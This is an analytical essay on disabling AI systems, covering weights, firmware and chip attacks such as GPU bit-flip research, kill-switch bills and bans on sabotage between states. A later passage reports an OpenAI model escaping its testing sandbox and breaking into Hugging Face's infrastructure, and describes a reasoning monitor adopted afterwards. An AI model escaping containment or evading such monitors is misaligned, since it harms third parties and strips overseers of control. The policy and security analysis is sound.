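# Banning the Deliberate Disabling of AI Systems, and Whether Such Bans Can Be Enforced

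## What it means to override an AI system

An active override of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate act that stops or severely impairs the system against its operator's will. Examples include a hacker wiping the system's files, a chip maker remotely locking processors it has already sold, and a government ordering a company to switch off a model the company wants to keep running. The term has no established legal meaning, and more familiar terms such as "kill switch" and "sabotage" cover only some of these cases.

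On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced Claude models, and the company disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Six weeks later, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means of shutting them down. Whether the law should require such a power, divide it among several parties or forbid it depends largely on what an override does to a system, which varies with the part of the system being overridden.

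### From the model down to the power supply

A chatbot running in a data centre, for example, is built in layers, with the model at the top. The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until they produce useful answers. The weights are stored on disk as files. Serving software loads those files into memory, accepts requests from users, passes them through the model and returns the results. It also controls who may log in. Drivers run below the serving software and turn its requests into instructions for a particular make of chip.

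The next layer is firmware, which the US standards agency NIST describes as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's own memory when the power goes off. Many devices get few or no firmware updates in their lifetime. Beneath the firmware, the chips do the arithmetic. They are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), with attached memory that holds the weights while the model runs. The chips sit in a building with a power supply, cooling and network cables. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that large AI projects often need thousands of specialised chips in one cluster, inside a data centre that draws large amounts of power.

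Each layer needs the ones beneath it, so a power cut stops everything above, while deleting a model leaves the chips free to run another. The layers also differ in how easily an owner can replace them. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. They aim to show regulators where control is feasible, but the point also applies to destruction, because an attacker cannot easily deprive an owner permanently of something the owner can easily copy.

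### Stopping the software

Disabling an AI system in software means interfering with its weights, serving software or drivers while leaving the hardware intact. This need not stop the system entirely. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the congressional bill would require a developer to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the computing power a model gets, disable single capabilities, and shut the model down completely. An intruder with the developer's access could do all of this, and could also delete or alter the weights.

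Recovery usually means loading a clean copy, and where nobody has damaged anything it means little more than switching the service back on, as it did after Anthropic's shutdown in June. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company judged that it could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic said on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. Some "trusted" American organisations had regained access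 to one of the two models a few days earlier. Most customers went without access for nearly three weeks, and the length of the stop depended on the order rather than on any repairs.

Covert damage is harder to undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists covert operations that degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model's weights, among the possible forms of sabotage. An operator who does not know that the weights are bad has no reason to restore a backup, and by the time someone checks, the recent backups may have the same damage. Recovering from a backup therefore depends on someone noticing the damage and working out when it began.

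Many people have access at this level: the operator's administrators, the staff of the cloud company that rents out the machines, the developer if it hosts the model itself, and anyone who steals credentials from any of them.

### Corrupting the firmware

A device with corrupted firmware may not start, and then even a clean copy of the model cannot run on it. Regenscheid warns in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* that a successful attack on firmware could leave a system inoperable, perhaps permanently, or in need of reprogramming by its original manufacturer. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which catalogues defences against known types of attack, lists motherboards, hard drives and video cards among the devices at risk. GPUs belong to the same family as video cards. Network equipment is also at risk, and the usual example of an attack at about this level is the 2022 attack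 on the satellite company Viasat, which overwrote key data in customers' modems.

We can only guess how long it would take to repair firmware across thousands of AI chips. If each device keeps a protected spare copy of its firmware and can reload it without help, the operator may lose a day. If technicians have to open the racks and reprogram boards one at a time, or ship them back to the maker, the operator could lose weeks or more. NIST therefore asks manufacturers to build devices that protect against unauthorised firmware changes, detect any that occur, and recover from them quickly.

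Fewer people can reach the firmware than can reach the software. The manufacturer can, because it writes the updates. The operator's most privileged administrators usually can, and so can technicians with physical access and anyone who handles the equipment on its way to the data centre. An outside attacker generally has to take control of one of those routes first.

### Disabling the chips

Disabling a chip can mean physically damaging it, maliciously changing its circuits during design or manufacture (a hardware trojan), or locking it so that it won't work even though it is undamaged. Whoever holds the key can reverse a lock, but an operator without the key has to replace the chip, just as they would a burnt one.

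Chips disabled in an attack are slow to replace, mainly because supply is limited. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as highly inelastic, with a handful of firms dominating design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication needs. A buyer who suddenly wants several thousand chips has to wait. Damage to the building can also put chips out of use, even if they survive, until power or cooling is restored. Hendrycks and colleagues place strikes on data centres at the extreme end of the range of sabotage they consider. Designers, fabricators and assemblers have access to the chips before they are sold, and anyone who can get into the building has access afterwards.

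People who merely run a program on the same chip also belong on that list. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) induced errors in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. Each error flipped a single bit from 0 to 1 in the weights of an image-recognition model. The top label from ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was right for 80.26% of the test pictures before the error and 0.08% after it. The average over five models fell from 71.26% to 0.08%, slightly below the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing at random among the test's thousand possible labels.

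The models kept returning answers, but the answers were worthless. The definition of an override therefore has to cover crippling a system as well as stopping it.

The result has limits. The figures are the worst of fifty attempts for each model. The damage depended heavily on where the error fell. Of the four errors the team tried, two ruined every model, while the other two altered only the fine digits of a number and moved the average accuracy by 0.02 of a percentage point. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and no errors appeared on the other two GPUs in the study, including the A100, a data-centre GPU. The models were fairly small image classifiers, and the team did not try a large language model. Error correction, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped one, was also off. Lin and colleagues recommended turning it on, though it slows machine-learning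 work by 3% to 10%.

That advice no longer looks sound. In August 2026 the same three researchers and Aditya Rajeev reported in *GPUThor* (2026) up to 23,500 times as many flipped bits as in earlier attacks on GPUs, and concluded that error correction is not a secure defence. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack forced a reset every two hours and killed every job on the card, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Within a day the card's fault reporting marked it as defective and due for replacement. The team also counted 387 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and two that it changed to the wrong value without reporting an error. The attack has been confirmed on four workstation cards. NVIDIA saw no errors on cards with the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres, though The Next Web cites a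 report that one form of the attack may still work on the A100. The researchers see no complete fix without new hardware.

For anyone drafting a ban, it matters that the three levels describe where the damage occurs, which may not be where the attack began. Here, an attack that starts in an ordinary program with no special privileges ends with someone replacing a card. The weakness also comes from the physics of densely packed memory and nobody built it in, so a rule against installing hidden switches would not cover it.

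### Who is doing the overriding

The definition depends on the will of the operator, meaning the person, company or state that runs the system. When Anthropic serves Claude to the public, Anthropic is the operator and its customers are users. When a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the hospital is the operator, and the model's developer is a supplier, like the maker of the chips. An operator that shuts down its own system does not override it, even if the shutdown is abrupt and users object. An accident that disables a system is not an override either.

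A supplier can override a system by withdrawing a licence, closing an account or sending out an update that disables a product. It may have decent reasons, such as an unpaid bill or stolen chips. The operator may also have agreed to this in a contract and later regretted it, in which case it is unclear whether the operator's wishes at signing or at the time of the override should count.

A government can get the same result by giving orders to the supplier. In the June case, Anthropic was both supplier and operator, and it switched the models off itself. The case still fits the definition because Anthropic acted under legal compulsion and would otherwise have kept the models running. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and disputed the grounds for it, but did not dispute the government's power as such. In the same statement, Anthropic supported a government's ability to block unsafe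 deployments, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

The congressional bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would be a statute of that general kind. The Department of Homeland Security would issue an emergency order and the company would carry it out; officials would get no direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu Agency explains. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's title uses "kill switch" broadly. An off-switch is any built-in means of stopping a system, whoever controls it. Strictly, a kill switch is an off-switch controlled by someone other than the operator. The bill would leave the switch with the operator and let the government order its use.

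The remaining actor is the hostile attacker, who may be an outsider or an insider, a criminal or a foreign state. An override by a hostile attacker is sabotage, whether the attacker works openly or in secret. States can act in two of these roles. A government might lawfully order a shutdown at home and also sabotage a rival's data centre. The machines in both places could fail in exactly the same way, and the two acts would differ only in the authority behind them.

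### Commands and built-in limits

An override also requires someone to act after the operator has the system. This requirement separates an active command from a passive limit, which the maker fixes before the sale. US export controls on AI chips use performance thresholds (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so a company that wants to sell to a restricted market has to sell a weaker chip. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which would keep a buyer from joining them into a very large cluster. With either kind of limit, the buyer knows on the day of purchase what the chip will do, and nobody can later reduce what it does. Sastry and colleagues treat remote enforcement through hardware as a separate option, which would involve active commands.

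Licences that expire are hard to classify as active or passive. One of the chip off-switch designs that Ansari surveys gives each chip a usage allowance, which shrinks with every authorised computation. Withholding the next allowance is enough to stop the chip, so nobody has to send it a command. It makes most sense to count this design as active, because whether the chip works next month depends on a decision that someone has yet to make. A cap that the maker sets once and nobody can alter would count as passive, even though the chip also stops when it reaches the cap.

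### Banning the act or banning the means

A ban could forbid carrying out an override (a use ban) or forbid building in or keeping the means to carry one out (a capability ban). The law on chemical weapons began with a use ban and later added a capability ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also prohibited making and keeping them and set up inspections to verify compliance.

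Bans on use and bans on capability need different kinds of verification. Investigators enforcing a use ban start after something has gone wrong. They have to notice that a system has failed, rule out an ordinary fault and establish who was responsible. If the failure is a silent memory error, they might not notice it at all. Inspectors enforcing a capability ban have to work while everything still runs normally, looking for something its owner would want to hide. This could be a backdoor, which is a concealed means of access or control that the operator has not agreed to, or a trojan in a chip's circuits. Attestation, a cryptographically signed report of which code a device is running, could help them find a backdoor but would not by itself reveal a trojan in the circuits.

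Verification of this sort is poorly developed. Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and found that the ones most necessary for checking a treaty were also the least mature. For one of them, a meter on the chip that counts its computations, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough chips had it. These mechanisms mostly verify what a chip has computed or enforce a limit on it, so the finding bears on overrides only indirectly. Still, proving that a chip contains no hidden switch looks at least as hard as proving how much computation it has done. Some of the proposed hardware would also work against a capability ban, because a device that can enforce a limit on a chip can usually stop the chip.

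A capability ban is also hard to scope. It would miss unintentional weaknesses, such as memory errors. Read literally, it would also cover features that operators want. A manufacturer could ruin firmware through the same channel it uses to repair it, and the controls that let an operator halt its own model in an emergency would work just as well for an intruder. A use ban avoids both problems, but it leaves all of those means in place and relies on the fear of getting caught.

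There are four main positions on the power to override an AI system, and they overlap. A state could, for example, outlaw foreign sabotage and still require off-switches at home. Supporters of a ban would outlaw disabling an AI system that someone else operates, the means of doing so, or both. Congressman Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran would require off-switches so that developers of the most powerful systems could always throttle, suspend or shut them down. Advocates of shared control would divide authority over the switch among several parties so that no company or government could use it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep sabotage available as a threat, in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), where any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project.

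## The case for a ban

Opponents of overrides could ask for either of two bans. A ban on kill switches in chips and online services would stop suppliers, and governments that pressure them, from disabling what customers already depend on. Chip makers and foreign buyers have the most obvious reasons to want this ban. A ban on sabotage between states would allow kill switches but forbid governments to attack each other's AI systems. The arguments for it come mainly from arms control and cyber diplomacy.

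### The H20 dispute

The public argument about kill switches in AI chips grew out of one about smuggling. US export controls bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but officials can't easily track chips through chains of resellers in other countries. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites a median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That would be 6% of China's capacity for running AI models and 10% of its capacity for training them. Estimates vary widely, with higher ones putting the shares at 30% and 40%.

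Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved or gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) within days, with the same location requirement.

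Location verification can work by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Network delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is, and using several servers narrows down the area. Kellerman describes a start-up that programmed an NVIDIA H100 to exchange such signals with Google data centres and located it to within 500 km. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not Hanoi from the Chinese city of Nanning. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says the method can be accurate to about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

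Knowing where a chip is does not stop it from working, but the Senate bill would also require the Commerce and Defense departments to spend up to a year studying additional mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce would then have to require any mechanisms it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to mean slowing a chip down or fitting it with a kill switch. The bill uses neither term, but the reading is fair because disabling a chip modifies its functionality.

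Chinese officials also had access to the bills. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The H20 is a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for China to stay within US export limits, and Washington had agreed earlier that month to let sales resume. NVIDIA replied on 5 August with a blog post in English and Chinese. Its author was chief security officer David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

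The Chinese government suspected that NVIDIA's chips had a kill switch, and some people in Washington wanted to add one. NVIDIA had to answer both, so its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made a factual claim, that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and a policy claim, that they never should. Only testing could settle the factual claim, and tests for hidden functions have limits.

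### Would a kill switch be a gift to hackers?

NVIDIA's first argument for a ban is that a secret means of control is a weakness that its owner has chosen to leave in place and that somebody else may eventually find. The company wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". It contrasted kill switches with Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in computer processors that governments and industry worked together to remove after researchers found them. Deliberately building in a comparable weakness would reverse that policy.

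The objection about secrecy is the easiest to answer, because a law could require the maker to publish the kill switch's design and protect only the key. Publishing the design would not answer NVIDIA's broader objection that any such control is a single point of failure. Anyone who steals the key, or bribes or coerces its holder, gains the rightful holder's power over every chip the key controls. If the control is hardwired, an update cannot remove it.

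A firmware update can already ruin a device, so NVIDIA's update keys are already valuable to an attacker. But a data-centre operator normally decides when to install an update and can try it on a few machines first. A remote kill switch has to remove that safeguard, because it would be useless for enforcement if the operator could decline it.

NVIDIA cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993, as a precedent. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with keys it held in escrow. NVIDIA recalls that researchers found fundamental flaws and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The comparison supports the concern about confidence better than the concern about hacking. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users defeat the check that guaranteed government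 access and still use the encryption, but it didn't give criminals the government's access. Blaze's result suggests that smugglers might disable the kill switch in AI chips, which would hurt the policy but not threaten honest buyers.

A wiretapping case in Greece supports NVIDIA's point better. Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges had lawful-interception functions so that police could tap lines with proper authority. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over these functions and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a control can work as designed for someone with no authority to use it.

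NVIDIA also had to explain why remote wiping on a phone is acceptable when a kill switch on a GPU is not. It answered that the phone's owner chooses and controls the feature, whereas a hardwired kill switch would be like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This is close to the distinction between an off-switch held by the operator and a kill switch held by somebody else. That distinction gives a ban a workable boundary that would keep the operator's own emergency controls legal. The boundary works less well for rented machines, because a cloud company will want to be able to cut off a customer who stops paying, and both have some claim to be the user.

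The company's examples of what a kill switch would endanger include CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines. Later drafts of the Chip Security Act exclude chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, so most of these devices would be unaffected unless they depend on a model running in a data centre.

NVIDIA asked governments not to require kill switches, but it did not ask for a law forbidding them. A company can keep its own promise for as long as it likes without such a law. The same distinction between not requiring something and prohibiting it recurs in the later history of the bill.

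### What became of the Chip Security Act

The House began to loosen its bill before the H20 dispute. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, accepted on-site audits and company certifications as chip security mechanisms alongside signal timing. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the smuggling of NVIDIA chips to China. By then the bill did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected writing rules, processing licences and preparing reports to take ten more employees and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. A worldwide system for disabling chips would presumably need more.

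Huizenga then offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, would give Commerce a year to require mechanisms that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported chip. Commerce would still study improvements afterwards, but the study would no longer have to cover modifying the functionality of stolen chips. The department would have to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks, and it could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness.

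The amendment also states that nothing in it may be construed to "direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence makes a device stop or slow down outside a permitted area.) The Center for AI Safety cites this clause as its reason for saying that the bill "prohibits" such vulnerabilities.

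The clause governs only what the Act may be read to order the Secretary to do, and it places no duty on NVIDIA or any other chip maker. A company could sell chips with a kill switch without breaking any rule in the amendment. The same list also preserves every other enforcement power that Commerce and other departments hold under existing law, whatever those powers may allow.

It is less clear whether the Secretary could choose to require a kill switch under the Act. Read literally, the clause means only that the Secretary isn't ordered to require one, and elsewhere the amendment lets the Secretary require any enhanced mechanism he or she finds appropriate. But the same list also provides that nothing directs the Secretary to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, and Congress would have had little reason to include that if the Secretary could apply them there anyway. Read together,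 the items look like limits on the Secretary's power, and a court might well treat them that way. The amendment therefore doesn't require remote disabling, probably doesn't authorise Commerce to require it, and doesn't forbid anyone to build it.

By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, approved all three for the final package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, who described the changes to the bills as minimal. As of 4 December, Congress had not published the package or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so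 the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but only the published text will show whether it still contains the kill-switch clause and how that clause is worded.

### A tracker without a switch

NVIDIA has moved towards accepting location checks. Eastland recalls that an industry group NVIDIA belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before senators questioned its chief executive about export controls, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. The software lets neoclouds verify the identity and location of their GPUs during audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

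Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program, or agent, on the operator's machines and a monitoring service that NVIDIA runs. The agent sends the service data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration. In its technical description, NVIDIA calls the agent read-only, meaning that it doesn't change the machine's settings. The company publishes the source code so that customers can check. The agent also collects signed measurements from the GPU, which a separate NVIDIA service compares with the values that genuine, unaltered firmware should produce. This check, called attestation, works on NVIDIA's two newest families of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper family, which includes the H100, the H200 and the H20.

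The software therefore can't disable a chip, and the new requirement doesn't change that. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA might see a chip in a forbidden country but would have no technical means of deactivating it. NVIDIA might not even see the chip, because someone who has smuggled GPUs into China has good reason not to install the agent. The software covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the estimated number smuggled in 2024 alone. The announced requirement doesn't cover US providers or companies that run their own GPUs without renting them out. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a provider that refuses.

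The requirement weakens the distinction NVIDIA drew in 2025, when it defended features that were optional and under the user's control, and introduced this program as a service its customers could choose to install. Foreign neoclouds no longer have that choice. A provider that refuses might lose access to new chips or technical support, though this is a guess because no penalties have been published. Losing support is different from having a chip disabled, but it is still pressure from the supplier, and a ban limited to kill switches wouldn't cover it.

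NVIDIA's commercial interests help explain which controls it resists. A foreign customer who suspects a kill switch has a reason to buy from someone else. The company tells investors to expect no revenue from China, yet its weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion there between August and October 2026, Eastland reports. It also led the lobbying in 2025 that removed another export measure from the defence bill. China also has an interest, since doubts about American chips make Chinese ones easier to sell at home. These interests don't make the security argument wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer evidence from people with no stake in the answer.

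### Power over every buyer

Many foreign buyers would worry as much about the switch's rightful holder as about someone stealing control of it, which is the danger the security argument is based on. Kellerman points out that a power to disable exported chips would give the United States power over everyone who had bought them, including friendly countries.

His analysis draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who introduced the idea of "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Global networks such as finance and the internet tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it, and countries that joined the network for commercial reasons can't easily leave. This power depends on asymmetry, since no country could threaten the rest if each had its own hub.

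AI chips fit this description at the design stage. Kellerman puts NVIDIA's share of the market for AI chip design at between 70% and 95%, so a feature that NVIDIA adds under American law ends up in data centres worldwide. Washington used its position in August 2020, when it threatened to cut off foreign chip makers from American software and equipment if they kept supplying the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's supply of chips suffered badly. But such export controls affect only future deliveries, so a country that fears an embargo can stockpile chips. The stockpile would be no use if Washington could lock the chips remotely.

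Kellerman was writing about the original 2025 bill, which included a study of ways to modify stolen chips. He thought the government could plausibly order companies to disable chips in wartime, though he conceded that this would be difficult. The later amendment makes such an order less likely. He also expects the power to disable chips to weaken if China develops good alternatives to NVIDIA's designs. Europe may take longer to develop its own. The European Union aimed to raise its share of world chip production from 10% to 20% by 2030, but he cites a forecast of 11.7%.

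This power doesn't depend on having a kill switch, which is a problem for a ban on them. Kellerman's own example is the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allied air forces fly. It appears to have no secret kill switch, despite rumours, but it needs American maintenance, software updates and intelligence data. A former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that the United States essentially controls this whole chain and can block it. AI chips also depend on updates and spare parts, though less acutely. Users of hosted models depend completely on the supplier, which runs the machines. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to switch off two models with only a letter.

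A ban on kill switches would assure a buyer worried about sovereignty that the chips it already owns will keep working, at least for a while, but it wouldn't make the buyer independent. Congress could forbid American companies to build kill switches, but a later Congress could repeal the law, so the buyers most afraid of the US government would find it hard to rely on. An importing country could instead refuse to admit chips with kill switches, and China's summons of NVIDIA was a step in that direction. The importer would then have to find the kill switches itself.

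### Promises not to cut customers off

Suppliers of online services have made promises to reassure foreign customers. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that if any government ordered the company to suspend its cloud services in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means available, including in court. Microsoft offered to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. In case it lost, it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to continue the service.

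Microsoft promised to fight such an order but did not promise to disobey it. Unless a court suspends the order, it can take effect during the legal challenge, so a customer could win the case and still spend weeks offline. The Swiss backup is therefore more interesting, because it is meant for a case where service is cut off. An equivalent backup for an AI service would have to include the model's weights and enough chips to run them, and a developer may be very reluctant to leave the weights with anyone else.

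A dispute the following month showed how easily customers can be unsettled. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true if the prosecutor lost his account while the court's service continued, but a promise about services in general is little comfort to someone who is locked out.

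Contracts can cover any means of cutting a customer off, including closing an account or withholding an update, whereas a ban on hidden kill switches would cover only the hardware or code that contains them. But contracts bind only those who sign them, so a contract between Microsoft and a European ministry would not restrain a foreign intelligence service.

### A rule against sabotage between states

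Most countries already punish a private hacker who breaks into a computer system and disables it. A ban on sabotage between states would apply the same principle to governments, whose agents rarely face another country's courts.

Diplomats could build on existing norms and proposals. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, which included Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through computer operations that breach their international obligations. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would commit states not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies. In 2018 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a body of former officials and technical experts, proposed that states should not tamper with products during development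 or production if that could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. These texts cover computer systems in general. The drafters of an AI version would have to decide whether to protect a model, a training run or a data centre in its own right, or only when a hospital or power grid depends on it.

That dependence is the humanitarian reason for a ban. If a hospital uses a hosted model to read scans, anyone who disables the data centre also disables part of the hospital, and the attacker may not know that the hospital is a customer. Earlier state sabotage has spread in this way. The 2022 attack on Viasat's modems, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although the turbines kept turning. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which US prosecutors blame on Russian military intelligence officers, entered through Ukrainian accounting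 software and reached a hospital network in Pennsylvania. AI services could make such accidents more common because otherwise unrelated customers rent the same machines and use the same few models.

A second danger is that a government retaliates for an accident. Large computing clusters break down often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival state causes 1% of serious failures, and that early evidence suggests sabotage in 90% of those cases and in 5% of accidents. Out of 10,000 failures, 90 of the 100 caused by sabotage would look like sabotage, but so would 495 of the 9,900 accidents. Only 90 of these 585 apparent attacks, or about 15%, would be real, so a government that retaliated every time would usually punish an innocent country.

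A ban could help prevent mistaken retaliation if it gave states an agreed way to ask questions first. It could also give officials some reason to suspect a fault before sabotage, if they believed their rival was mostly keeping to the rule. But it might make matters worse, because a leader who suspects a treaty breach may feel obliged to respond to an incident that he or she could otherwise have ignored. The benefit depends on how well investigators can establish what happened and who was responsible.

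A ban could also reduce the pressure to strike first. A state with access to a rival's systems may lose it at the next update, when a stolen password or an undiscovered flaw may stop working. If it fears that the rival has similar access, it may decide to strike while it can. Suppose the state would lose 100 units if the rival struck first, and 20 units in reprisals and lost trade if it struck first. If its own strike would reliably prevent the rival's, attacking is the better choice once it puts the chance of being attacked above 20%. A ban that raised the loss from striking to 50 units would raise that threshold to 50%. The rival could work this out as well and would have less reason to fear a sudden attack, which lowers the danger on both sides.

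The weak assumption in this argument is that a first strike would work. If both states keep backups and spare data centres, neither can disarm the other, and the temptation to strike first is small with or without a treaty. Defensive measures might then achieve much of the ban's purpose. A treaty does the most good when systems are fragile and attackers can reach them, but a state also loses the most under those conditions if its rival cheats.

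Hendrycks and colleagues would object that a complete ban removes the threat MAIM relies on to restrain a dangerous AI project. A narrower rule could partly answer this objection by protecting hospitals, power grids and other civilian services, but not frontier training runs. India and Pakistan have a roughly similar rule for nuclear installations. Under an agreement signed in 1988, neither may attack the other's, and every January they exchange lists of the sites it covers. AI systems are harder to list than nuclear sites because an operator can move a model to another building in an afternoon, and the same data centre may process hospital scans on one rack and train a frontier model on the next.

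## The case for requiring off-switches

Supporters of mandatory off-switches worry about an AI system that is doing damage while its operator can't or won't stop it. A law that forbade building in ways to disable AI systems, or forbade governments to order a shutdown, would protect that system as well as useful ones, such as those that read hospital scans. People who argue for such a ban mostly assume that an AI system does more good running than stopped.

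An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 illustrates this worry. One of its models had escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking skills at the time, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). On 23 July, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu pointed out in its announcement that no rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene when a model misbehaves.

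The incident supports the argument less than its timing suggests. OpenAI contained the breach, so it could evidently stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a monitor the company has since adopted, which reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the company lacked an alarm in July, and a law requiring only an off-switch would not have provided one.

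### Which companies the bill covers

Lieu had a draft before OpenAI's disclosure. The text on his website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, and press reports on the introduced bill give the same thresholds and penalties.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties only if it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that,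 so these thresholds could change.

Senator Rand Paul raised the question of scope in September when he blocked a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator John Kennedy had tried to pass by unanimous consent. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Lieu's bill mostly wouldn't require this, because a hospital that only uses such software doesn't sell it, and few makers of medical software earn $500 million from a frontier model. But Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, notes in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill covers companies that build frontier models into their own systems, which many state bills did not. She still expects most of the work to fall on the model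 developers, since the shutdown functions have to be in the model before anyone can build on them.

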